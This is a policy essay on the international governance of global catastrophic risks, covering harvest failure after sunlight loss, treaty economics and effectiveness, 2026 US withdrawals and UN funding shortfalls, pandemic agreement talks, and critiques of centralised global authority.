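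Neither publication appears to have changed UNDRR's priorities much. UNDRR's *Annual Report 2025* describes helping more than 90 countries with information, finance and preparation for disasters. At its main conference in June 2025, many participants saw a recent landslide that buried a Swiss village as proof of the value of preparedness, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025). That is a reasonable lesson for an office that mostly helps countries with floods, storms and landslides, but it does not help anyone plan for several years of failed harvests.

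### Three ways to lose the harvest

A large asteroid, a super-volcano or a nuclear war could each darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that a very large eruption could leave 1 to 2.9 billion people short of food, and that a nuclear winter could starve up to 5 billion.

The warning would depend on the cause. The International Asteroid Warning Network might announce an asteroid years in advance. Local observatories might detect signs of an eruption weeks or months ahead, but many volcanoes are poorly monitored and no global body would issue the alert. Nine regional centres would warn aircraft about the ash, but none is responsible for warning farmers on other continents. In a nuclear war, military systems might detect missiles minutes before they landed. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests could detect the explosions only afterwards.

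After that, the tasks would be much the same in all three cases.

| Task | Closest existing body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how dark and cold it will get, and for how long | World Meteorological Organization and national weather services | A clear duty to produce the forecast for food planners |
| Estimate harvests and food stocks | UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | A plan for a worldwide loss lasting several years |
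| Deliver emergency food | World Food Programme | Capacity, since it feeds over 100 million people a year, not billions |
| Keep food trade open | World Trade Organization | Strong rules, since governments may restrict exports during shortages |
| Change crops and use animal feed for people | National governments | An agreed international plan |
| Decide which countries get scarce food | Nobody | Any procedure at all |

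The last two tasks could save the most lives. The world's grain stocks are roughly 30% of a year's use, and about a third of all grain goes to animals. Suppose normal use is 100 units a year and the harvest falls to 60:

with normal use: shortfall = 100 − 60 = 40 a year, so stocks of 30 last nine months

with no grain for animals: shortfall = 67 − 60 = 7 a year, so stocks of 30 last over four years

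This is only a rough guide, because people would also lose meat and milk, and a severe nuclear winter could reduce harvests far more. But after a moderate loss of sunlight, the world could have enough grain and still suffer a famine if governments failed to share it. In 2007 and 2008, although the rice harvest had not fallen, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted exports, which helped roughly triple the world price.

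If only hazard-specific bodies existed, each would need its own food plan or have to rely on another body's. Astronomers, volcanologists and nuclear inspectors know little about grain markets, and their three plans would mostly repeat each other. A general office could write a single plan that took effect when forecasters expected a large fall in world harvests, whatever the cause. It could arrange the weather forecasts in advance, ask exporters to agree not to ban sales, and help countries test crops that tolerate cold. It still could not deflect an asteroid, monitor a volcano, or force a government to export food while its own people were hungry.

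A single plan would also have a political advantage. Some nuclear-armed states opposed even a UN study of nuclear war, but they could hardly object to preparing for a volcanic eruption. The same preparations would help after a nuclear war, provided that governments had already distributed the plan and the authority to carry it out, because a coordinating office in New York or Geneva might not survive.

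This example does not prove that the world needs an all-hazards body, because governments could instead ask FAO and the World Food Programme to prepare for a global harvest failure from any cause. These agencies already employ people who understand crops, stocks and deliveries. Their mandate would cover only one consequence, which is much narrower than responsibility for every catastrophic risk.

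### Mixed designs

One compromise is to have a single body assess all hazards while separate bodies regulate each one. A scientific panel like the one Bressler and Alstott propose could compare hazards and study their connections, while nuclear inspectors and health agencies kept their own rules and powers. This makes sense because assessment benefits from a wide view, while inspection needs detailed knowledge of particular plants and materials. The weakness is that the panel's findings may not lead to action. For example, Stauffer and colleagues reported that no global fund was dedicated to extreme volcanic risk, but no agency had a duty to respond to that finding.

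A coordinator above the existing agencies could assign such findings to someone. The UN already has a version of this coordinator. At a July 2026 meeting chaired by UNDRR's head, Kamal Kishore, 36 UN bodies adopted priorities for their joint work within countries in 2026 and 2027, according to UNDRR's *United Nations Senior Leaders call for stronger joint action* (2026). The group could add a global loss of sunlight to its agenda without a treaty or a new office.

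But Kishore cannot give orders to FAO or the World Health Organization, which answer to their own member states. The UN Environment Programme has a similar role among environmental treaties, and Rhodes and Kemp found that it often struggled to coordinate them because it had too little money and there were too many separate agreements. A coordinator for catastrophic risk would probably have the same trouble unless governments gave it funds to share with agencies that cooperated.

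Agencies can also agree on their roles without a higher body directing them. Sundaram and Mani describe a framework for responding to a deliberate release of disease, which sets out what more than a dozen organisations would do if the target were people, animals or plants. It is informal and non-binding, and the biological weapons treaty's small support unit coordinates the work with Canadian funding. Nobody has used the framework to respond to a real attack, so its value is uncertain. But a similar agreement for a loss of sunlight would be cheap, and in writing it the agencies would find out which tasks none of them expected to do.

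It is probably best to keep specialists in charge of detecting, preventing and regulating each hazard, and to make one named agency responsible for each major consequence that several hazards share. A small coordinating group could then handle conflicts between hazards and dangers that no other body is responsible for. The Sendai Framework expires in 2030, so governments will soon have to decide what replaces it. They could use the new agreement to name the agency that must plan for a worldwide harvest failure, and require that agency to test its plan with the specialists who would give the warning.

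## Why states join, refuse or leave

Governments would have to fund any of these bodies and accept its rules. Protection from a global catastrophe is a global public good because it reaches every country, including those that did not help pay for it. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride. But free riding explains only some refusals, and it is a much smaller obstacle to a cheap scientific panel than to a disarmament treaty.

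### When one state will pay for everyone

A government that considers only its own country's interests gains from paying for a body alone if:

its share of the benefit × the fall in probability × the loss avoided > the cost

The following numbers are invented. A body costs $100 million a year, which is close to the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate. It lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected benefit is:

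0.0001 × $50 trillion = $5 billion a year

The world gets back fifty times what it spends. Whether any single state would pay depends on how much of the benefit it receives.

| | State with 1% of the benefit | State with 25% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain per year | $50 million | $1.25 billion |
| If paying alone costs $100 million | Refuses | Pays |
| If taking part costs it $20 billion | Refuses | Refuses |

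Three of the small states could share the cost at about $33 million each and all be better off, but each would rather stay out while the others pay. The large state would also prefer that others pay, but if none do, it is still better off covering the full cost itself. Something similar happens with asteroids, where NASA pays for much of the world's search.

In the last row of the table, other governments ask the large state to give up a military advantage that it values at $20 billion a year. It still expects to gain only $1.25 billion, so it refuses. The others could not sensibly buy its consent either, because the whole world's expected gain is only $5 billion. The state would accept out of self-interest only if the agreement cut the yearly risk by at least 0.16 percentage points, sixteen times the reduction assumed here. A nuclear treaty might do that, but nobody can measure the reduction,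 so a government that values its weapons can assume a low figure.

Governments are probably less willing to pay than the formula implies, because preventing a disaster wins few votes and the cost appears in this year's budget.

### One strong country, everyone's total or the weakest link

States' decisions also depend on whether one willing state can do the job. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, written for Resources after the 2007 Bali climate conference, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three cases. Some goods need a single best effort (Barrett's example is asteroids), some depend on everyone's combined effort (climate change), and some depend on whoever does least (smallpox). Barrett's *Why cooperate?* adds others, including mutual restraint, where states agree on what none of them should do. Apart from Barrett's three examples, the placements in the table are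 rough.

| What protection depends on | Risks or tasks that fit | Effect of one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid, designing a vaccine, assessing the science | Small, if another capable state acts |
| Everyone's total effort | Cutting emissions, storing food for a failed harvest | In proportion to the country's size |
| The weakest member | Containing an outbreak, preventing laboratory leaks, controlling AI systems that anyone could copy | Possibly total |
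| Mutual restraint | Nuclear war, biological weapons, solar geoengineering | Possibly total |

Barrett imagines that astronomers discover a massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and probably wipe out humanity. He is confident that somebody would pay to deflect it, because a single country would gain enough to do so alone. The argument is convincing if the collision is certain. If the chance of a collision were 3%, and a cheaper forecast would be available next year, governments would have more reason to wait.

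Eradicating smallpox was harder because every country had to take part. The disease killed more than a million people a year when the campaign began, nearly all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained too, since they could stop routine vaccination, which was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he had met, the disease might have survived. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could repeat the achievement today. When success depends on every country, it makes sense for rich states to pay for the work of poor ones, because spending at home can't make up for a failure abroad.

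Barrett considers climate change the hardest of the three problems. Each country produces only a fraction of emissions and benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave countries no reason to join or comply. Canada's emissions were more than 30% above its limit when Barrett wrote, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the protocol.

A catastrophe can make cooperation easier if everyone knows exactly where it begins. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can then coordinate countries easily, provided that avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Another invented example shows why. Ten countries can each cut emissions by 10 units for $10 billion, and each would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. If they all know that the world must cut exactly 100 units, and nine have done their part, the tenth decides the outcome:

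100% × $100 billion = $100 billion, which is more than the $10 billion cost

Now suppose the necessary cut could be anything from 0 to 200 units, with every value equally likely. The tenth country's 10 units change the odds by only 5 percentage points:

5% × $100 billion = $5 billion, which is less than the cost

If all ten acted, each would still gain an expected $50 billion for its $10 billion, but each now has a reason to stay out. Better science could help by narrowing the range, a benefit that supporters of a scientific panel seldom mention. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens, however, probably have no such threshold.

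### What 224 studies found about treaties

A government deciding whether to accept a treaty also has to judge whether it will work. The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured treaties' effects. It then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

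Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. A few seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour.

The team also compared four design features. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. They also found signs that treaties negotiated among more countries had weaker effects, perhaps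 because negotiators dilute the text until everyone can accept it.

If treaties negotiated among many states without penalties tend to fail, most proposals on catastrophic risk are likely to struggle, because they would involve 193 states and leave out penalties. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because trade treaties differ from treaties on catastrophic risk. Members of a trade treaty can deny its benefits to a country that stays out or cheats, but no one can exclude a country from the benefit of avoiding a nuclear war. The success of trade treaties is therefore weak evidence of what a treaty on catastrophic risk could achieve. The Montreal Protocol did well partly because it restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a similar reason to join.

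The result for enforcement may also partly reflect the kinds of problems on which states agree to enforcement. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where countries want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so adding penalties to a treaty on a malign problem might only reduce its membership. The review also notes that some researchers judge a treaty's effectiveness by whether it solved the problem, and others by whether it changed what governments did.

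Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects when states signed a treaty, smaller ones when they ratified it, and none when it came into force. This timing is odd because penalties, the only feature that helps, apply only after a treaty comes into force. Governments may adjust early because they expect the penalties, but the studies cannot confirm this.

The method has limits. To combine studies of child labour with studies of pollution, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which expresses the result relative to its uncertainty. A small effect in a very large sample can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. Almost every country has joined the children's convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some fields may lack rigorous studies.

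For catastrophes, the lack of measurable effects means least of all. Suppose a treaty halved the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%:

chance of 50 years without war, no treaty = 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

chance of 50 years without war, with the treaty = 0.995^50 ≈ 78%

A treaty that reduced extreme risk could be one of the most valuable ever signed, yet a historian could hardly tell whether it had worked, because fifty peaceful years would be the most likely outcome with or without it. The synthesis is good evidence that governments should not expect much from signing a treaty alone, but it cannot show whether a particular treaty on extreme risk would fail.

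### Which bodies the United States is leaving

In January 2026, President Trump ordered the American government to leave 66 organisations, 31 of which belong to the UN. The table shows those with some connection to catastrophic risk, beside comparable bodies that the White House memorandum does not list.

| Field | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and nature | The UN climate convention, the climate and biodiversity panels, the International Union for Conservation of Nature | World Meteorological Organization, UN Environment Programme |
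| Weapons | UN Register of Conventional Arms, Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | International Atomic Energy Agency, Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Coordination and law | UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, International Law Commission | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction |
| Food | None | Food and Agriculture Organization, World Food Programme |

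The order does not list the World Health Organization because the United States had already announced in January 2025 that it was leaving. The Ukrainian centre was set up in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of the UN's agencies, would be an obvious place to coordinate work on several hazards at once.

A state can remain a member of a body after its government orders withdrawal. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. A state leaving the climate convention must give formal notice and then wait a year. According to the memorandum, the review of other organisations is continuing, so the list could grow.

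Free riding does not explain these decisions very well. A free rider wants the work to continue and hopes others will pay for it. The climate panel costs its members so little that leaving saves almost nothing, and the White House gave other reasons, which included American sovereignty and prosperity. In the formula's terms, the government counts the body's influence as a cost, or puts its benefit at zero or below. Making the panel cheaper or sharing the bill more fairly would not change that assessment.

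The table is more encouraging for inspectorates than for scientific bodies. The order keeps the United States in the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, which check other countries' weapons, as the United States wants. But a country can remain a member without paying, as the chemical inspectorate's budget crisis shows.

A body that needs only money can survive one state's refusal. In the invented example, if the state with a quarter of the benefit left, the others would still gain $3.75 billion a year for $100 million. Similarly, in May 2025, four months after the United States announced that it would leave the WHO, the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%. But if an agreement depends on mutual restraint among the great powers, no amount of money from the other states can make up for one power's refusal.

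### The UN's unpaid dues

Many of the proposals would rely on the UN for staff or money, and the UN has been short of cash for years. On 28 January 2026 Secretary-General Guterres wrote to member states that the organisation risked "imminent financial collapse" (CTV News, *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse*). Unpaid dues had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025 (The Express Tribune, *UN faces 'imminent financial collapse'*, 2026).

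The United States owed by far the most. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) puts its debt at $2.2 billion, which exceeds the year-end total for all countries, presumably because the figure includes the 2026 bill. The UN Charter makes dues compulsory, but the only penalty for not paying is that a state can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. It keeps any Security Council seat and veto it has.

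An accounting rule worsens the effect of late payment. At the end of a budget period, the UN must credit members with whatever it has not spent. If it budgets $100 and members pay $77, it can spend only $77. The other $23 counts as savings, so the UN must deduct it from what members owe next, although it never had the money. Arise News' *UN warns of imminent financial collapse as member states default on dues* reports that members paid 77% of their dues in 2025, and that in January 2026 the UN had to return $227 million that it had not collected.

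Guterres warned that the UN could run out of money by July and might have to close its New York headquarters in August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders, according to The National (2026). The Assembly did meet in September and October. But a lack of money had already disrupted the UN's work by May 2025, when Singapore's delegate said at a budget discussion that the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific had needed to shut its offices for three months (UN Geneva's *UN faces deepening financial crisis* (2025)).

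At the same meeting, the European Union's delegate said that the burden could not fall only on countries that pay on time. Free riding spreads because a government that is willing to pay its share while others do may become much less willing when it seems to be covering someone else's. A new office on the regular budget would also be exposed to late payments, which is a good reason to give it a separate fund, even though donors can also stop giving.

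### Five years of pandemic talks

Five years after governments decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement, the text they adopted in May 2025 still binds none of them, even though Covid-19 had given them as strong a reason to cooperate as any recent event. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but no country can sign it until governments finish the annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them.

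The annex is meant to solve a weakest-link problem. The world needs the first country that finds a new pathogen to share samples and genetic data at once, but sharing may harm that country. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments quickly banned flights from southern Africa. Countries that share may also be the last to get the vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because it could not afford the vaccines that foreign companies made from them.

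In return, under the agreement, participating companies would make about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it free. That would raise the poorer countries' share of the benefit, the first term in the formula. Governments adopted a similar arrangement for influenza in 2011, under which vaccine makers promise the WHO part of their output in exchange for virus samples.

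Negotiators have two designs for the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Under the Africa Group's "federated model", pathogens and data would stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it could use them (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union has proposed a hybrid. Both designs include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may share them, and when a company's obligations begin.

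The details determine who has bargaining power. Once a genetic sequence is on an open database, a company may be able to design a vaccine from it without asking anyone. At the talks in November 2026, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan argued that finding a sequence is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries would share quickly only if they could see what they would get in return.

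Governments also disagree about the contracts. More than 80 states submitted drafts in December 2025, and some want the annex to include complete standard contracts. The alternative is to set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each company later. This would be faster to agree on but would leave poorer countries unsure of what they had been promised.

In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, a campaign group, describes the September round as calm, with some convergence but no consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that after two more weeks of talks in November,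 members again promised to finish by May 2027. Even then, sixty countries would have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

The obstacle here is hard bargaining more than free riding. Nearly all the governments negotiating want an agreement, but they disagree over how to divide its benefits. Each side can hope that the other will give way first, and missing deadlines has not yet harmed either of them. A new pandemic would harm both, but an agreement reached then would come too late to be useful.

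### The October declaration and what else states accepted

The UN's political declaration on pandemics should have been much easier to agree on. The July draft, the UN's *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), asked governments to recognise that the world was still insufficiently prepared and to welcome the pandemic agreement. It also affirmed that states bear primary responsibility for their people's health. Under a silence procedure, a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline.

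The United States and a few other countries objected to the pandemic declaration, so leaders could not adopt it by consensus on 25 September as planned. The General Assembly instead passed it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Argentina and Israel joined the United States in voting against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The American delegate had complained of "divisive ideologies" and of references to the unfinished annex. The declaration is not binding, so the objection can't have had much to do with cost.

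A majority of states can proceed without a reluctant great power when it only wants to make a statement or set up a panel, as happened in the votes on the UN's new scientific panels. States have also accepted some harder commitments. A treaty to protect life in the high seas took effect in January 2026, after nearly two decades of discussion and without US ratification. It regulates an area that no state owns, which made it easier to accept than rules about laboratories or weapons within states' own borders.

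The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect in September 2025, are a closer comparison with the pandemic agreement. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, but they now bind most states.

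The difference is partly procedural. An amendment to the regulations binds every member that does not reject it in time, whereas the pandemic agreement will bind only those that ratify it. A government that takes no action because it is busy, divided or mildly doubtful will therefore be bound by the amendment but not by the agreement. Founders of a treaty on catastrophic risk could use the amendment rule for later updates, but they would still have to persuade each government to ratify the original treaty.

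## The case against central control of global risk

Some critics would oppose a powerful global body even if it cost nothing and every government wanted to join. They argue that separate authorities can correct each other's mistakes, and that a world government could become more dangerous than the hazards it controlled. Other critics worry more about the small group of people who have so far defined the risks than about central power.

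### Lerner's argument for nation-states

The most detailed critique is *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018). Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University in Virginia, takes the title from the Bible story in which God gives people different languages to stop them building a tower to heaven. Lerner thinks humanity may be safer divided, for six reasons:

1. Countries have different stakes in each danger, so they are unlikely to agree on a common response.
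2. A single institution tends to settle on one view and ignore people who disagree.
3. Separate authorities can try different responses and compare the results.
4. Separate authorities act as backups for one another.
5. Voters can remove a national government but would have little control over a global one.
6. Rivalry between nations drives people to solve hard problems.

Lerner concludes that nation-states would handle catastrophic threats better, and endanger liberty less, than a global ruler "emboldened by a crusading faith to save Mankind".

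Countries have different stakes in global risks. Moderate warming could help farmers in parts of Russia and Canada. An asteroid is unlikely to land in Germany, which covers only 0.07% of the Earth's surface, but a large enough impact would ruin German harvests wherever it happened. Lerner also presents the opposing argument that, for some dangers, 194 countries cannot protect themselves from one careless country, however careful they are.

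The examples of groupthink support the argument less well. Lerner cites the American failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and Israel's surprise at the 1973 war, but these were failures of national agencies. Another example is the fear of global cooling in the 1970s, but a later count of papers from 1965 to 1979 found 44 that predicted warming and seven that predicted cooling. The examples are a good reason to have several independent teams, but those teams could work for governments, universities or international bodies.

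Backups help for the same reason as separate bodies for each hazard, since independent systems seldom all fail together. Lerner also applies this to the search for solutions. Suppose ten teams work on a problem, and each has a 10% chance of solving it:

chance that at least one team succeeds = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The result holds only if failures are independent, which Lerner admits is hard to achieve. The space shuttle Challenger had backup seals, but the same cold weather affected them all. Governments whose advisers have the same training could also fail together.

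Accountability is a more serious problem for a global body. Before anyone could hold a world vote, someone would have to decide whose votes count and how. Lerner complains that supporters of "global governance" usually leave this vague, which lets officials claim to speak for humanity when nobody can vote them out. However, national governments answer only to their own citizens. Americans could punish their government for letting a deadly virus escape from a laboratory, but Kenyans could not, even though the virus might kill them too.

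Lerner's favourite model, the Manhattan Project, is a poor example of accountability. The American government built the first atomic bombs quickly, but it hid the work from voters and nearly all of Congress, and the project created one of the worst global hazards. A critic writing for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, points out that governments are solely responsible for the threat of nuclear war. Rivalry has a similarly mixed record, since the competition that took Americans to the Moon also produced large numbers of nuclear missiles.

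### What applies to a panel

Most of these objections concern bodies that can give orders. The table compares a world government with a panel that can only publish reports.

| Objection | World government | Advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| States will not agree | Strong, since they would lose sovereignty | Weak, since the General Assembly has recently created two |
| Group thinking | Serious, because one mistake could become law everywhere | Real, but governments can ask other experts |
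| Fewer experiments | Serious wherever one rule replaces many | Slight, and a panel can compare national results |
| Fewer backups | Serious if national agencies close | Slight if they keep their own staff |
| Weak accountability | Serious | Moderate, since members choose what to stress but decide nothing |
| Less rivalry | Possible | Slight |
| Tyranny | Possible | Practically none |

A panel may still polarise opinion on its subject, and an office with little power may give other agencies an excuse to ignore the long term, but neither can oppress anyone. Lerner could answer that weak bodies gain power, and cites two legal scholars who expect voluntary programmes to prepare the way for binding law. That sometimes happens, but governments have to agree to it, and the climate panel still has no power to give orders after 38 years.

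Lerner is also inconsistent about voluntary rules. He doubts that scientists would give up exciting experiments because of a code of conduct, but later recommends voluntary guidelines for AI, like those biologists adopted for genetic engineering in 1975.

### Why lasting despotism counts as an existential risk

A global despotism would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's prospects never recovered, even though it would leave most people alive. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a lasting global regime as an example of what Toby Ord calls an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia".

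In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains how such a regime could survive. Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Caplan thinks succession weakened totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin and Mao stayed firmly in power until they died, even when millions starved. Their successors were less willing to continue the terror, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can isolate its officials from the outside world, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind its rivals and may eventually lose to them.

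Officials of a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to compare with their own, and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. New technology might also solve the problem of succession. The party could use brain scans or genetic tests to exclude doubters, or keep one leader alive indefinitely. Caplan thinks better surveillance would matter less, because past regimes already controlled ordinary people through police terror, and the real threat to them came from secret doubters at the top.

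Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease and rises to 25% if only one remains. He acknowledges that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much of the argument depends on keeping countries independent. The chance of an existential catastrophe in the strict sense would be lower, because a regime that fell after 1,000 years would not be a permanent loss.

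Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does, and that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might conquer the others without anyone's consent. Caplan replied that a world government would begin as a democracy but could decay later, when no free country remained outside it. He also thought no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to conquer the others, though he offered little evidence for this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* sides with Caplan on the main point, arguing that even if Bostrom is right about how dangerous future inventions could be, a powerful global government would probably increase existential risk.

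Caplan expects fear of catastrophe to be one route to world government. Countries might sign a broad environmental treaty, give an agency power to enforce it, and gradually become a political union. Since 2008, countries have mostly moved away from union. Britain has left the European Union, the United States is leaving dozens of international bodies, and the UN has gained a member. Caplan puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 0.1% if the number of countries never falls.

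He does not treat the danger as urgent either. In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. His chapter also concedes that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore partly about how often such claims turn out to be true.

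### Safeguards and what they cost

Caplan's main safeguard is competition between governments. People and money can leave a badly run country, and everyone can see which policies work. This safeguard rules out a world state but is compatible with treaties, inspectorates and panels. These arrangements can have narrower safeguards, each with a drawback.

A treaty can limit a body's mandate by listing exactly what it may do. One health security expert told Nathan and Hyams that "mission creep", the gradual expansion of an organisation's work, is a reality of bureaucratic politics, so member states should have to approve any expansion. However, a body with a limited mandate may lack authority over a new hazard when it appears.

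The right to leave protects a state against an international body that abuses its power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires only three months' notice to withdraw. But North Korea announced its withdrawal and then built nuclear weapons, so an easy exit can also help the states that most need inspection avoid it.

The nuclear inspectorate can report a violation, but only the Security Council can impose penalties on every state. This division prevents any single official from both accusing and punishing a country, but it also makes a quick response difficult.

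Cremer and Kemp warn that emergency powers often become permanent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the disaster. This does not show that the powers caused the deaths, because badly run countries might have both more deaths and more emergency powers.

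An expiry date is useful only if renewal is difficult. Parts of the Patriot Act had an end date, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. In the Security Council, an expiry date also affects which members can end a measure. The sanctions imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place by vetoing their removal. If the sanctions had needed renewal, any permanent member could have ended them by vetoing the renewal.

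### Whose values define the risks

Cremer and Kemp are at least as concerned about experts as about rulers. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines the beliefs that people should use technology to become something better than human, that morality requires the largest possible total of well-being, and that the effects of our actions on the far future often matter most.

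Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Cremer and Kemp add that the main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area, and that billionaires paid for much of the work.

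These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. A panel might have to count a permanent ban on advanced AI as a catastrophe if it used this definition, but not if it defined catastrophes by the number of deaths.

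Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of catastrophe and extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. A scientific panel could then estimate the chance that a pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity, and leave others to judge which futures are good.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that a belief few people hold can still be true. People can oppose the deaths of billions without a theory about the far future, so the objection is much stronger against a mandate written in terms of lost potential than against one written in terms of deaths. Even with a mandate written in terms of deaths, panel members would have to choose which hazards to examine first and which remedies to mention.

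National quotas like those on the UN's AI panel only partly address this, because people from 40 countries could share one philosophy and one source of funding. A panel on catastrophic risk would also need members from different disciplines and with different ethical views, and should publish who funds their research. One policymaker Nathan and Hyams interviewed made a similar point about scientists' social backgrounds, and did not want policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few".

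Cremer and Kemp would also have ordinary citizens judge the experts' recommendations. They argue that the future belongs to everyone, that varied groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters would block measures that might kill them. The claim about varied groups rests partly on mathematical and computer models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers did better than a group of more able but similar ones. In those models, everyone can recognise a better answer once someone finds it, but with AI or engineered pathogens, people might not learn who was right until after a disaster.

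Voters do not reliably restrain governments either. The United States, Britain, France and India were all democracies when they built nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp can reply that the public had little say, since governments used the nuclear threat to justify secrecy and the American president can order a nuclear attack alone.

A small global citizens' assembly is possible. Before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery, who discussed climate change online and wrote a declaration. No government had to act on it. A similar group could tell a scientific panel which risks its members would accept and why, while governments kept the final decision. Lerner would probably object that nobody had elected the group, but most expert panels are also unelected.

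### Agenda and cost for poorer states

Many poorer countries object when powerful states decide which dangers the UN should discuss, and where. Britain held the Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. Pakistan, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, complained that the Council, where most countries have no vote, was taking over the work of other UN bodies.

Poorer countries do not all agree, however. Pacific island states, which rising seas could make uninhabitable, welcomed the 2007 debate. In 2021 Niger and Ireland proposed a Council resolution on climate and security, but India voted against it and Russia vetoed it.

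Poorer countries also have reason to check the experts' figures. In the mid-1990s, economists writing for the climate panel valued a life in a rich country at about 15 times a life in a poor one, because they based the values on what people could afford to pay for safety. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the method. Governments approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value lives. Ranking catastrophic risks by economic damage would have the same flaw, since a famine among very poor people might hardly affect world output.

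Membership fees are a small part of the cost for poor countries. The poorest each pay 0.001% of the UN's regular budget, and at that rate they would each pay $100 a year towards a panel that cost $10 million a year. It costs them far more to employ people who can read the drafts and attend the meetings, and still more to follow new rules on laboratories or disease surveillance. Rich countries could pay for this, as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

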